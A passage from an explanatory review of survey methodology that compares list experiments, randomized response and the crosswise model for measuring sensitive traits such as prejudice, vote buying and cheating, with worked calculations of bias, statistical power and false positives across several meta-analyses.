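Blair and colleagues write that they were "frankly quite surprised" to find so little evidence that people hide their prejudices from surveys. Researchers have long assumed that they do, and prejudice was one of the first topics studied with list experiments, after drug use. The average bias is about −1 for both religious prejudice and prejudice about sexual orientation. For racial prejudice it is +3.8, meaning that people admitted to slightly more prejudice when asked directly than in list experiments, although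 the credible interval (−2.4 to +9.5) includes zero.

One of the nine racial experiments asked whether Barack Obama is a Muslim. With 3,551 respondents, it has the most precise gap, +9 points, and so the largest weight. Belief in that rumour isn't quite the same as racial prejudice, and some people may have claimed to believe it just to show their dislike of Obama. The other eight experiments, weighted by precision, have an average gap of about +2 points. Four of them come from a 1994 survey, in which people overreported anger about personal matters, such as a black family moving in next door, by about 12 points and underreported anger about policies, such as affirmative action, by about 10. The standard errors are more than 10 points, so even these differences may be due to chance. The list estimate for anger about a black neighbour was −4.6 percent, though a true share can't be negative.

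Two more experiments on race asked whether respondents held an unprejudiced view, so Blair and colleagues classified them as overreporting and left them out of the racial average. In one, by Jennifer Heerwig and Brian McCabe, 84 percent of respondents said directly that they would support a black presidential candidate, compared with a list estimate of 70 percent. In the other, the direct figure was 7.5 points higher than the list estimate. Hidden prejudice would produce gaps in this direction, but neither gap is statistically distinguishable from zero.

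Blair and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing bias. List experiments may not give people enough privacy, so that they hide their prejudice there as well as in direct questions. Alternatively, people may hold the views they report, at least on the narrow questions that researchers have asked. Blair and colleagues avoid strong conclusions because list estimates are very imprecise, even after pooling.

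If the first explanation is right, researchers can't tell from the near-zero averages how much prejudice people hide, but if the second is right, they can ask directly and avoid the expense of a list experiment.

Rinken and colleagues think it is too early to conclude that people report their prejudices honestly, and they offer a more specific version of the first explanation. In 2020 they asked 1,965 Spaniards in a web survey how many of several groups they felt antipathy towards. The control list contained labour unionists, multimillionaires, compulsive gamblers and drug dealers, and the treatment list added immigrants. Overall, 15.9 percent admitted antipathy towards immigrants when asked directly, while the list estimate was 12.4 percent. The gap, calculated from unrounded figures, is +3.4 points, close to the racial average in the meta-analysis.

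Among people in the centre and on the right, the list estimate of antipathy was about 8 points higher than the direct one, as expected if they were hiding some of it. On the left, 5 percent admitted antipathy directly, but the list estimate was −11 percent, because people who saw the longer list reported antipathy towards fewer groups on average than those who saw the shorter one.

Opposite pressures on different groups can cancel out a gap, but they can't produce a negative share. Rinken and colleagues suggest that some left-wing respondents deliberately lowered their count. Suppose a woman dislikes drug dealers, gamblers and multimillionaires, but not immigrants. On the control list she answers "three". When the list also includes immigrants, she answers "one" or "two", because "three" could be taken to include them. If a tenth of a group lower their answers by one, the list estimate for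 the group drops by 10 percentage points. These lower counts would make prejudice look rarer than it is and hide the increase in honesty that the list produced among other respondents.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The negative estimate on the left is significant only at the 90 percent level, and the 8-point difference among other respondents isn't significant. Rinken and colleagues also found the contrast by looking through the results for different groups, so it may be partly a product of that search. They do argue against simple confusion as the explanation, because both political groups took almost the same extra time over the longer list, about 5 seconds, and there is no obvious reason why only people on the left would misunderstand it.

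The survey methods give some support to the second explanation. Of the 42 experiments in the three prejudice literatures, 34 had no interviewer (30 were online and 4 used self-completed questionnaires), while 46 of the 53 experiments on vote buying and authoritarian regimes used face-to-face interviews. Respondents in the prejudice surveys may have answered direct questions candidly because no interviewer was present, leaving little for the list experiments to detect.

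The same pattern makes it difficult to tell whether people admit prejudice more readily than selling a vote, or whether they are more honest on a web form than with an interviewer at the door. Blair and colleagues wanted to test the effect of survey mode but couldn't, because mode was so closely tied to topic. A gap near zero in a web survey is weak evidence about how openly the same people would answer an interviewer, let alone an employer.

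## How much the bias varies and how little one study can detect

Blair and colleagues found a small average bias of −3.5 points for underreported traits, but the true bias varies a great deal from one study to the next, so it can be large in an individual survey.

### The chance of a large bias

The published predictive intervals allow a rough estimate of how often a large bias should occur. In a normal distribution, the middle 95 percent of values span 3.92 standard deviations. The 95 percent predictive interval for underreporting runs from −26 to +19, or 45 points, so the standard deviation of the true biases is about 11.5 points. For overreporting, the interval from −13 to +36 implies a standard deviation of about 12.5 points. The 50 percent intervals imply almost the same figures, so the normal curve fits the published intervals reasonably well.

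The percentages in the table are arithmetic based on these spreads. Blair and colleagues don't report them.

| Direction that researchers expected | Average bias | Spread | Chance of more than 10 points in that direction | Chance of more than 20 points in that direction | Chance of a bias in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underreporting | −3.5 | 11.5 | 29% | 7–8% | 38% |
| Overreporting | +12 | 12.5 | 56% | 26% | 17% |

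On the same approximation, the bias in a new underreporting study would average about 10 points in absolute size, although the signed average is only −3.5. Blair and colleagues mention that researchers who know the sign and plausible size of a bias could adjust their direct estimates, but adding 3.5 points to every direct estimate of an underreported trait would reduce the typical error only from about 12 points to 11.5.

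Knowing the topic helps more. For vote buying, the predictive interval implies a spread of about 8.4 points around an average of −8.4, which gives about a 42 percent chance that the bias is more negative than −10 points. For racial prejudice, the same calculation gives less than 1 percent, but it rests on nine experiments, which are too few to reveal much about rare cases.

The last column of the table is a reason to doubt the calculation. Taken literally, it means that in almost four out of ten studies of embarrassing traits, more people falsely claim the trait than falsely deny it, which is hard to believe of theft or drink-driving. Part of the spread probably comes from the lists.

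A study by Luks and Monson, which Blair and colleagues include in their supplement, used several versions of the harmless statements to measure how many people were angry or irritated about gay and lesbian couples being allowed to marry. When asked directly, 38 percent said they were angry and 41 percent irritated. The four lists about anger produced estimates of 24, 28, 47 and 58 percent, and the four about irritation produced 19, 27, 37 and 48 percent. Each estimate has a standard error of about 8 points, so chance explains some of these differences, but it would rarely produce a range that wide. The choice of harmless statements can't have changed how people felt about gay marriage. Lists with four harmless statements gave higher estimates than lists with five for anger, but lower ones for irritation.

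If imperfect lists account for part of the spread, the true biases vary by less than 11.5 points and the chance of a bias beyond −10 points is lower than 29 percent, but the gaps alone can't show how much lower.

Junkermann, Wolter and Ehler (2019) found a similar spread in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, which pooled 303 gaps from 124 samples and counted a gap as positive when it went in the expected direction. The true effects have a standard deviation of 9 to 10 points, and the 95 percent predictive interval runs from −11 to +28. They conclude that list experiments work on average, but that researchers can't count on the next one working. Many of the experiments are probably the same ones that Blair and colleagues used, so the agreement mostly confirms the calculation.

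### Why list experiments are so noisy

One survey could in principle settle how large the bias is on its own topic, but it would need to be very large. Blair and colleagues use the example of a survey of 2,000 people in which half have the trait and the bias is 10 points. Their formula for the variance of the direct estimate reduces to

V(direct) = p(1 − p) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of respondents and p is the share who say "yes". If 40 percent say "yes", this is 0.24 / 1,999, and its square root is a standard error of 1.10 percentage points.

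For a list experiment that shows each list to half the sample, the variance is

V(list) = [π*(1 − π*) + 4V(Y) + 4cov(Y, D)] / (N − 1)

where Y is the number of harmless statements that apply to a person and D is 1 if the person has the sensitive trait and 0 otherwise. The last term measures whether people with the trait tend to count more harmless statements. In the experiments that Blair and colleagues collected, the variance of Y averages 0.75 and the covariance about 0.025. The bracket is therefore 0.25 + 3.00 + 0.10 = 3.35, and the standard error is 4.09 points.

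The list experiment has about 14 times the variance of the direct question, so it would need 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question asked of 2,000. About 90 percent of the list experiment's variance comes from the harmless statements, which protect respondents by making their totals hard to interpret.

A direct question can still be less accurate, because extra respondents don't remove its bias. Researchers usually compare the two methods by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. If the list is unbiased, it is more accurate when the squared bias of the direct question exceeds the difference between the two variances. In this example that difference is about 3.1/N, so the list is more accurate if the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents or 3.9 points with 2,000. These are the thresholds in *Errata on Blair,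 Coppock and Moor (2020)*. The original article gives 5.5 and 4.

Proving that a bias exists requires a larger bias or a larger sample, because the gap has to be too big to be due to chance. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 respondents, the bias must exceed about 16 points for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the conventional target for statistical power. The next table uses the formulas above to extend the calculation to other sample sizes, assuming that everyone answers both formats and that the errors of the two estimates are independent. "Detecting" means finding a gap that is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

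| Respondents | Standard error of the list estimate (points) | Bias above which the list is more accurate (points) | Chance of detecting a 5-point bias | Chance of detecting a 10-point bias | Chance of detecting a 20-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 9% | 22% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 13% | 39% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 22% | 66% | over 99% |
| 5,000 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 46% | 96% | over 99% |

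Blair and colleagues compared the 264 experiments in their collection with these two thresholds. For 98 of them (37 percent), the direct question would probably have been more accurate than the list. Another 107 (41 percent) were large enough for the list to be more accurate, but too small to demonstrate a bias reliably. Only 59 (22 percent) were large enough for both purposes. That count may be too high, because sampling error makes many gaps look larger than the true bias. But some studies used more precise designs than the standard one the thresholds assume, which would tend to make the count too low.

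Comparing groups is even harder. A list experiment with 2,000 respondents has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the trait is more than 20 points more common in one than in the other. With 3,000 respondents, the difference must still be 18 points. Testing whether one group hides more than another takes similarly large samples. In the imaginary foxhunting district described earlier, a researcher would need about 2,000 respondents for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 25-point difference in bias between the city and the countryside.

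### What a null result means

With so little power, a study that finds no significant gap may have missed one. Suppose a list experiment with 1,000 respondents finds a gap of −4 points with a standard error of 6. The 95 percent interval runs from about −16 to +8, so the gap is not significant, but this doesn't show that people answered honestly. If the bias is drawn from the distribution for underreported traits in the first table, the result lowers the chance that the bias is below −10 points only from 29 percent to about one in eight.

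Larger studies can rule out more. Coppock's experiment on "shy" Trump supporters had more than 5,000 respondents, and its interval for the gap runs from about −4 to +10 points. That rules out a large hidden Trump vote, but not one of 3 or 4 points, which could decide a close election.

In *Two-Sided Sensitivity Bias in Surveys*, a study of attitudes to same-sex marriage in Argentina, Díaz, Díez and Dion warn that opposite pressures on respondents also make researchers more likely to miss a real effect.

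Blair and colleagues apply the same caution to their own averages. They acknowledge that their finding of limited bias may be a case of "accepting the null", and conclude more carefully that average biases of 10 or 15 points can be ruled out in most cases. This fits their estimates for prejudice, where the credible intervals exclude average underreporting of more than about 8 points, but fits less well for opposition to authoritarian regimes, where the interval extends to −16. The conclusion applies only to the average for a topic, so a particular survey could still have a bias of 15 points.

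Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 1,000 respondents, a gap has to be at least about 12 points to be significant. If the true bias is 5 points, every significant result in the right direction will be more than twice the true size. A literature that consisted mainly of significant findings would greatly exaggerate how much people hide.

### Studies that were never published

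Many researchers told Blair and colleagues that they hadn't tried to publish a list experiment because it had found nothing. Missing null results make the average bias look larger than it is. If 100 unpublished experiments on underreported traits had an average gap of zero, adding them to the 196 in the collection with equal weights would change the average from −3.5 to −2.3. The overreporting average comes from only 68 experiments, so 30 missing null results would lower it from +12 to about +8.

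Other omissions would make the bias look too small. Blair and colleagues could only use experiments with both a list and a direct estimate, and some researchers may have left out the direct question because it was too dangerous to ask, for instance about support for an armed group in a war zone. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* describes reliance on the original researchers' direct questions as a second source of selection, and *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* recommends asking both questions only where it is ethically feasible. If 50 experiments on such dangerous topics, with an average gap of −15, were missing, including them would change the underreporting average to about −6.

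Researchers' expectations also matter, because a null result disappoints those who set out to show that people hide something. Researchers testing a theory that people hide nothing, as Coppock did, would count the same result as a finding.

Discarding failed designs could also push the published average either way. If respondents undercount an embarrassing item, the list estimate falls below the direct one, and the researcher may decide that the experiment didn't work. Leaving out such studies makes underreporting look more common. But a researcher would also discard a list that produced an impossibly high share, which makes underreporting look rarer. Hatz and Randahl fear that researchers discard surveys with opposite pressures. Those surveys would have gaps near zero, so leaving them out moves the published average too far from zero.

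Standard tests for publication bias check whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. Blair and colleagues didn't use them because the experiments had different aims, and it wasn't clear which results researchers would have wanted to publish. Junkermann and colleagues did. Egger's regression showed no significant relationship between a study's precision and its result (p = 0.44). Another test, which estimates how many studies are missing and fills them in, added none. A third showed a weak correlation of −0.1, whereas publication bias would make it positive under the usual convention. *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann, 2021), the published version of the analysis, reports no evidence that publication bias inflates the average.

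This is mildly reassuring about missing null results. But such tests are unreliable when the true effects differ as much as they do here, and they can't detect whether researchers avoided asking direct questions about an entire topic.

### More precise designs

Several designs reduce the noise, and the table lists the gains Blair and colleagues collected from earlier work. The effective sample size is the number of respondents a standard list experiment would need for the same precision.

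| Design | Reduction in variance | Increase in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Double list experiment | 50% | 100% |
| Careful choice of harmless statements | 40–55% | 70–122% |
| List combined with an endorsement experiment | 12% | 14% |
| List combined with a direct question | 12–50% | 14–100% |
| List combined with known totals | 88% | 733% |

Miller also proposed the double list experiment. Respondents see two lists of different harmless statements, and the researcher randomly adds the sensitive statement to one of them. Everyone is therefore in the treatment group for one list and the control group for the other, and the researcher averages the two estimates. With 1,000 respondents, a double list is about as precise as a standard list with 2,000, so the bias needed to justify a list experiment falls from 5.6 to 3.9 points. The double list's variance is still about seven times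 that of a direct question.

In the analysis by Junkermann and colleagues, double lists seemed to perform worse than standard lists, producing smaller gaps in the expected direction. People who have seen a sensitive statement in the first list may be more guarded when they reach the second. But this comparison relies on the "more is better" rule, and a smaller gap isn't necessarily less accurate.

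The choice of harmless statements affects precision because most of the noise comes from them. If people who agree with one statement tend to disagree with another, most respondents will agree with a similar number of harmless statements, which makes the sensitive statement's effect on the average easier to detect. But similar totals also reduce privacy. If everyone agreed with exactly two harmless statements, an answer of "three" would reveal the sensitive trait.

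To combine a list with a direct question, researchers accept every direct "yes" as true and use the list only to estimate how many of the others have the trait. If 30 percent admit it, and an estimated 10 percent of the remaining 70 percent have it, the total is 37 percent. The total is too high if some people falsely claim the trait. Researchers can also supplement a list with an endorsement experiment, in which respondents rate a policy after a random half of them are told that a controversial group supports it.

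The largest gain comes from a study by Chou, Imai and Rosenfeld of an anti-abortion ballot measure, in which the researchers knew the actual vote totals. Researchers have such information on few topics, and if they already knew how many people privately held an opinion, they would have little need for a list experiment.

Private questionnaires and secret ballots can also measure bias, and they add no noise. If researchers randomly assign 500 people to an interviewer and 500 to a private questionnaire, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 3 points, roughly half the standard error of the gap in a list experiment with 1,000 respondents. The comparison misses whatever people also hide on the private form.

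## What the other meta-analyses found

Other meta-analyses of direct and indirect questions have headline results that differ from those of Blair and colleagues. Two meta-analyses of list experiments found an average difference of almost 9 percentage points. One for the crosswise model found about 5 points, and a well-known figure for randomized response is 11. These results are closer than they look, because some combine traits that people hide with traits that people exaggerate, and the 11 isn't a difference between two estimates of how common something is. Nearly all of the results depend on the "more is better" rule.

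### List experiments

*A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* (Li and Van den Noortgate, 2022) combined 246 effects from 54 studies. On average, list estimates were 8.9 points higher than direct ones. The difference depended on whether the survey took place in a collectivist or an individualist culture, whether the trait was desirable or undesirable, and how many harmless statements the list contained.

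Junkermann and colleagues found nearly the same average, 8.5 points. They screened 862 papers, assessed 143 and kept 89. They excluded, among others, papers with no direct question for comparison, papers that asked only harmless questions and papers with severe methodological flaws. Many surveys supplied several gaps, and the three statistical models they tried handle this differently, but all gave 8.5 or 8.6 points. An average that didn't weight results by precision also gave 8.5, so the choice of weights hardly matters in their data.

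Junkermann and colleagues then tested which study features go with a larger gap. Lists made more difference in Africa, Asia and the Arab world than in Western countries, and slightly more for desirable traits than for undesirable ones. The regional result fits the idea that people misreport more where an honest answer can harm them. But surveys outside the West also ask about different subjects, such as vote buying and support for the government, so the regional difference may partly reflect the difference in topics.

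These features explain only some of the variation. I² estimates the share of variation between results that is not due to sampling error. It fell from above 90 percent to 82.5 percent when Junkermann and colleagues accounted for the features of the surveys and questions.

### Randomized response

*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) covers 35 years of studies in two separate analyses. One pools six validation studies, in which records showed that everyone surveyed had the trait they were asked about, so every "no" was false. The other pools 32 studies that compared randomized response with ordinary questions but had no records to check the answers against.

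The figure of 11 points comes from the validation studies, in which, on average, 38 percent of people with the trait denied it under randomized response and 49 percent denied it under other methods. The gap between the resulting survey estimates is smaller, because those are shares of everyone surveyed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have committed benefit fraud. At these rates, 102 of them would admit it in an ordinary survey and 124 under randomized response. The estimates would be 10.2 and 12.4 percent, so the ordinary survey's would be only 2.2 points lower.

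The 11-point figure is not robust, even as an estimate of the difference in denial. The next table shows the percentage of false answers in the five validation studies that had a comparison group.

| Study | Randomized response | Face-to-face interview | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and Stem (1978) | 11 | 25 | |
| Locander and colleagues (1976) | 20 | 32 | 32 by telephone, 35 on a questionnaire |
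| Van der Heijden and colleagues (1998, 2000) | 51 and 54 (two versions) | 75 | 81 on a computer |
| Tracy and Fox (1980–81) | 43 | 40 | |
| Kulka and colleagues (1981) | 28 | 16 | |

Randomized response did better in three studies and worse in two. Using a statistical model, Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues estimate that 42 percent of answers were false in face-to-face interviews, 46 percent by telephone, 47 percent on questionnaires and 62 percent on computers. The published 49 percent is the simple average of these four numbers, so the one study that used a computer, in which most people lied whatever the method, counts as much as all five studies with face-to-face interviews. Compared with face-to-face interviews alone, randomized response had a rate of false answers 4 percentage points lower in the model, or about 7 points lower in a plain average of the table. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues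 acknowledge that six studies are too few to generalise from with much confidence. Everyone in these studies had the trait, so the studies also can't show whether the technique makes innocent people appear guilty.

The 32 comparison studies contain 226 questions, and randomized response gave the "better" estimate, by the usual rule, for about three quarters of them. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues measured the differences on the probit scale, which converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Ten percent of the curve lies below −1.28 and 16 percent below −1.00, so a rise from 10 to 16 percent is a probit difference of 0.28, the average they found. The same difference would turn 5 percent into 8.6 percent and 20 percent into 28.7 percent, so the change in percentage points depends on how common the trait is.

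The difference was larger in comparison with face-to-face interviews (0.39) than with self-completed questionnaires (0.24). Similarly, in the turnout surveys described earlier, list experiments made a difference by telephone but not online.

Differences also grew with the sensitivity of the topic. Four staff members at Utrecht University rated each question from 0 to 4 by how little honesty a researcher could expect. The average difference was about 0.2 for questions rated 1 and 0.4 for those rated 4. The ratings don't depend on the survey results, so they are better evidence than a sensitivity measure taken from the answers themselves. Some of the increase may still come from the probit scale, because the most sensitive behaviours are often rare and the same change in percentage points produces a larger probit difference when the estimates are low. Raising an estimate from 2 to 4 percent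 is a difference of 0.30, while raising one from 48 to 50 percent is a difference of only 0.05.

### The crosswise model

*A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas, 2023) found that crosswise estimates were on average 4.88 points higher than direct estimates across 141 items.

*Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior* (Sagoe and colleagues, 2021) compares crosswise and direct estimates for 89 items from 34 studies and finds an average difference of 0.49 on the probit scale. Of the 89 differences, 84 were in the expected direction. An increase of 0.49 turns a direct estimate of 5 percent into 12.4 percent and one of 20 percent into 36.3 percent. The two meta-analyses agree only if the typical direct estimate is around 3 percent, where a probit difference of 0.49 is about 5 points. That seems low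 for a literature with many studies of students and of cheating.

Part of the disagreement may come from how Sagoe and colleagues treated rare behaviours. In three items nobody admitted the behaviour when asked directly, and the probit of zero is minus infinity, so they used −3.5 instead. If the crosswise estimate for such an item were 3 percent, the difference would be 1.6 on the probit scale, more than three times the average effect, although the gap is only 3 percentage points. They also don't mention weighting by sample size when they describe their model, so a small study with an extreme result may count as much as a large one.

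Sagoe and colleagues also tested whether the crosswise model makes more difference for more sensitive items. They had no sensitivity ratings, so they treated an item as more sensitive the further its direct estimate was from 50 percent, reasoning that people find it awkward to admit what few others do. The difference between crosswise and direct estimates grew with this distance, and it was not statistically distinguishable from zero for items with a direct estimate of about 50 percent.

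The steepness of this relationship is unclear because the published numbers are inconsistent. The article gives a slope of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.15 and a t value of 3.72. The t value should be the slope divided by its standard error, which is about 0.5 here and not significant. If the standard error and the t value are right, the slope is about 0.56. That slope would also fit the other results better, since 0.08 is too small to explain how an average difference of 0.49 could vanish near 50 percent.

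A more basic problem with using the direct estimate to measure sensitivity is that the gap between direct and indirect estimates is calculated from that same number. Suppose 10 percent of people would admit to something if a researcher asked everyone, but by chance only 6 percent of a particular sample do. The low figure makes the item look more sensitive and also widens the gap, so apparent sensitivity and the gap will be correlated even if sensitivity has no effect. Careless answers to the crosswise question could produce the same pattern, because they push estimates towards 50 percent and so inflate estimates of rare traits most.

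Sagoe and colleagues advise caution. Thirty-nine of the 45 papers in their wider review started from the "more is better" assumption, and the researchers in 17 of those concluded that more isn't always better. Only eight papers assessed what happens when people don't follow the instructions.

### Paper and computer questionnaires

People may also be more open on a computer than on paper. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, pooled 460 comparisons from 48 samples with about 125,000 participants, most of them adolescents and young adults. Everyone answered direct questions on a form they completed themselves, some on paper and some on a computer, so the results measure the effect of the survey mode.

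Gnambs and Kaspar found that the share of people who reported a sensitive behaviour was 1.19 times as high on a computer as on paper, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.1 to 1.3. They call this an odds ratio, but their formula divides one share by the other. For rare behaviours, an odds ratio and a ratio of shares are almost the same. If 10 percent of students admit on paper to having used a drug, about 12 percent would admit it on a computer. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour, 1.17 for substance use, 1.14 for delinquency, and 1.07 for having been a victim of violence or abuse or having attempted suicide. Of these four, only the ratios for sexual behaviour and substance use were statistically significant.

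Gnambs and Kaspar found larger differences for more sensitive behaviours. They measured sensitivity by how often respondents to a separate survey of American teenagers skipped each question, which avoids the circularity in the crosswise analysis. Computers also made more difference when people answered alone than when they answered in a group, but having the questions read aloud through headphones didn't help.

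A meta-analysis from the same year, *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys* (2014), instead found no difference between paper and computer surveys. It attributed some of the large effects in older studies to sampling error in small samples. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different outcomes studied. Gnambs and Kaspar counted admissions of particular acts, such as shoplifting or cocaine use, whereas the other meta-analysis compared levels of social desirability. An earlier review that Gnambs and Kaspar discuss also looked at personality and social desirability scales and found only a small advantage for computers.

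If Gnambs and Kaspar are right, people still leave some behaviour unreported on a private paper form. At a direct estimate of 10 percent, the shortfall is about 2 points, far less than the average difference between direct questions and lists.

### Why the numbers differ

In the next table, negative gaps mean underreporting, as before. Where a meta-analysis also includes desirable traits, the gap is the average in the expected direction, with overreporting of desirable traits counted as negative too. For results on the probit scale and for the ratio, the last column applies the average effect to direct estimates of 5 and 20 percent. These conversions are rough because the effects vary with how common the trait is.

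| Meta-analysis | What it compares | Evidence | Published result | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair and colleagues | Direct question and list | 264 experiments | −3.5 for underreporting, +12 for overreporting | About −6 if pooled |
| Li and Van den Noortgate | Direct question and list | 246 effects, 54 studies | Lists 8.9 points higher | −8.9 |
| Junkermann and colleagues | Direct question and list | 303 effects, 124 samples | Lists 8.5 points better | −8.5 |
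| Schnell and Thomas | Direct question and crosswise model | 141 items | Crosswise 4.88 points higher | −4.9 |
| Sagoe and colleagues | Direct question and crosswise model | 89 items, 34 studies | 0.49 on the probit scale | −7 at 5%, −16 at 20% |
| Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues, comparison studies | Other methods and randomized response | 226 items, 32 studies | 0.28 on the probit scale | −4 at 5%, −9 at 20% |
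| Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues, validation studies | False denials by people known to have the trait | 6 studies | 49% with other methods, 38% with randomized response | −2 if 20% have the trait |
| Gnambs and Kaspar | Paper and computer, direct questions on both | 460 effects, 48 samples | Ratio of 1.19 | −1 at 5%, −4 at 20% |

The largest source of confusion about list experiments is that the meta-analyses treat underreporting and overreporting differently. Blair and colleagues keep the two separate, whereas Junkermann and colleagues and Li and Van den Noortgate average them together. Comparing the averaged 8.5 or 8.9 with the −3.5 for underreporting makes the studies seem to contradict each other. The fairer comparison is with the −6.

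That leaves a difference of almost 3 points, which a larger share of desirable traits can't plausibly explain. If the averages from Blair and colleagues held in the other collection, almost 60 percent of its gaps would have to concern overreporting for it to reach 8.5, compared with 26 percent in the collection of Blair and colleagues. Weighting isn't a promising explanation either, since it changed the result of Junkermann and colleagues so little.

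The choice of studies is a more likely explanation. Blair and colleagues kept experiments in which the list seems to have failed, including one in which HIV patients admitted to more risky behaviour when asked directly than through the list. Junkermann and colleagues excluded papers with severe flaws. If flaws are easier to notice when a result is strange, this rule would remove more gaps in the unexpected direction than in the expected one, which would raise the average. Finding out whether this happened often enough to matter would require comparing the two collections study by study.

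The techniques have been used to study different topics. In the randomized response collection, the most common subjects are cheating in exams (20 percent of questions), sexual behaviour (19 percent) and crime (17 percent), and two thirds of the studies used convenience samples, such as psychology students. In the crosswise review, 13 of the 45 studies are about drugs or other substances and eight are about academic misconduct, while only four are about attitudes to groups such as refugees or Muslims. A large share of the list experiments are about politics. A student who has cheated and a citizen who dislikes the president are hiding different things from different people, so the ranking in the table doesn't show which technique gets the most honest answers.

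Most of the randomized response and crosswise questions are about things people have done, so they are weak evidence of how often people hide opinions. The list experiments cover more opinions. Junkermann and colleagues recorded whether each of their items was an opinion, a trait or a behaviour, but their main results don't include a difference between these categories.

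## How far indirect estimates can be trusted

Nearly all of these averages are based on the assumption that indirect estimates are more accurate than direct ones. Researchers have tested this assumption by asking about things that almost nobody has experienced, and by surveying people whose behaviour they could look up. In these tests, the crosswise model often counted people as having done or experienced things they hadn't. List experiments were more accurate than direct questions in some studies and less accurate in others.

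### How the assumptions of the list experiment fail

A list estimate equals the true share only if people count the sensitive statement whenever it applies to them and its presence doesn't change how they count the other statements.

People who suspect that the researcher can work out their answers will leave the sensitive statement out of their count, just as they would deny it when asked directly. Some people answer an interviewer statement by statement instead of giving a number, which reveals the answer that the list should hide. Blair and colleagues also mention inattention. Someone who isn't listening can't give a truthful count, even with nothing to hide.

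Adding the sensitive statement can also change how people count the other statements, because it makes the list longer. *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (Wolter and Diekmann, 2021) describes a survey by Riambau and Ostwald that tested this with a statement about having been invited to dinner with the prime minister of Singapore. The list method produced an estimate that 12 percent had been invited. Riambau and Ostwald also looked at three earlier studies, which disagreed with one another, and concluded that lists probably inflate estimates. Researchers can guard against this by adding an impossible statement to the control list, so both lists are the same length.

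Strong feelings about the sensitive statement can lead respondents to report too low a count. Rinken and colleagues suspect this happened when their survey produced a negative estimate for left-wing Spaniards. The idea comes from a 2011 article on racism by L. J. Zigerell, and a handful of other studies report similar patterns for marijuana use and violent extremism. A few of the lists that Rinken and colleagues tried out before the survey also produced negative estimates. The great majority of left-wing respondents still counted at least one group, so they didn't reject the task altogether. The survey was online, so there was no interviewer to impress, but respondents may have cared how they looked to the people who run the panel, or wanted to protect their own self-image.

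### How careless answers create a gap

Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees have stolen from it and would all admit this if asked directly, so the direct estimate is 10 percent and the sensitivity bias is zero. A researcher then uses the crosswise model, with a mother's birthday in January, February or March as the harmless question. 900 employees follow the instructions and answer truthfully, while the other 100 skip the instructions and tick a box at random.

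Among the 900 careful employees, 70 percent should report "same": 2.5 percent because both answers are "yes" and 67.5 percent because both are "no". That makes 630 people. About 50 of the 100 careless employees also tick "same", for a total of 680, or 68 percent. The formula for the crosswise model then gives

(0.68 + 0.25 − 1) / (2 × 0.25 − 1) = 0.14

The indirect estimate is 14 percent, and the gap between the direct and indirect estimates is −4 points. Nobody lied in answer to the direct question, but a researcher who applies the "more is better" rule will conclude that more than a quarter of the thieves did.

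If a share r of respondents tick at random and the true share with the trait is π, the crosswise estimate will be (1 − r)π + r/2. Random ticking therefore pulls every estimate towards 50 percent. If nobody has the trait but 10 percent of respondents tick at random, the estimate will be 5 percent.

In a list experiment, the effect depends on how careless people answer. The next table again assumes that the true share is 10 percent and that a tenth of respondents are careless. It also assumes that the list has four harmless statements and that careless respondents answer the direct question correctly.

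| Format | What the careless tenth do | Estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswise model | Tick "same" or "different" at random | 14% | −4 points |
| List experiment | Pick any possible number at random | 14% | −4 points |
| List experiment | Give the same number however long the list is | 9% | +1 point |

People who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five. The difference of 0.5 is what we would see if half of them had the trait. People who always answer "two" add nothing to the difference, so they look like people without the trait.

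Careless people may also tick at random on the direct question. If all 100 of them did, the direct estimate would also be 14 percent and the gap would disappear. Carelessness can therefore create a gap only if the complicated format causes more of it than the direct question does.

### Questions about things almost nobody has experienced

Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) measured false positives by asking people whether they had a transplanted organ and whether they had ever had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Both are extremely rare where they ran the survey. The crosswise estimates were 8 percent for the transplant and 5 percent for the disease. When they dropped the harmless questions whose answers didn't match the expected frequencies, the estimates fell to 6 and 1 percent.

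Wolter and Diekmann extended this test to the list experiment. In late 2019 they surveyed 2,607 students at the University of Mainz and 3,203 members of a commercial online panel in German-speaking Switzerland, including a question about dengue fever. They randomly assigned each person to direct questions, the crosswise model, or one of the two versions of the lists. The crosswise estimates ranged from 5.2 to 14.7 percent and were 10.7 percent overall. The direct estimates in the Swiss sample were 3.0, 2.4 and 1.8 percent, so a few people answer even simple questions wrongly.

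Five of the six list estimates were not significantly different from zero. The exception was 9.6 percent for transplants in the Swiss sample, which Wolter and Diekmann can't explain. These results are encouraging for the list experiment, but each group had only 750 to 900 respondents. If answers to their harmless statements varied as much as the average in Blair and colleagues' collection, a single estimate would have a standard error of more than 4 points, and a false result of 8 percent could have not differed significantly from zero. The test of all three questions together, which is more precise, also found no significant inflation.

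Carelessness explains part of the crosswise model's failure. In the Swiss sample, 67 percent of the crosswise group spent less than 90 seconds on the six questions, and their false positive rate was about 12 percentage points higher than that of slower respondents. When Wolter and Diekmann later asked respondents whether they had clicked at random, fewer than 5 percent admitted it, so correcting for those admissions hardly helped.

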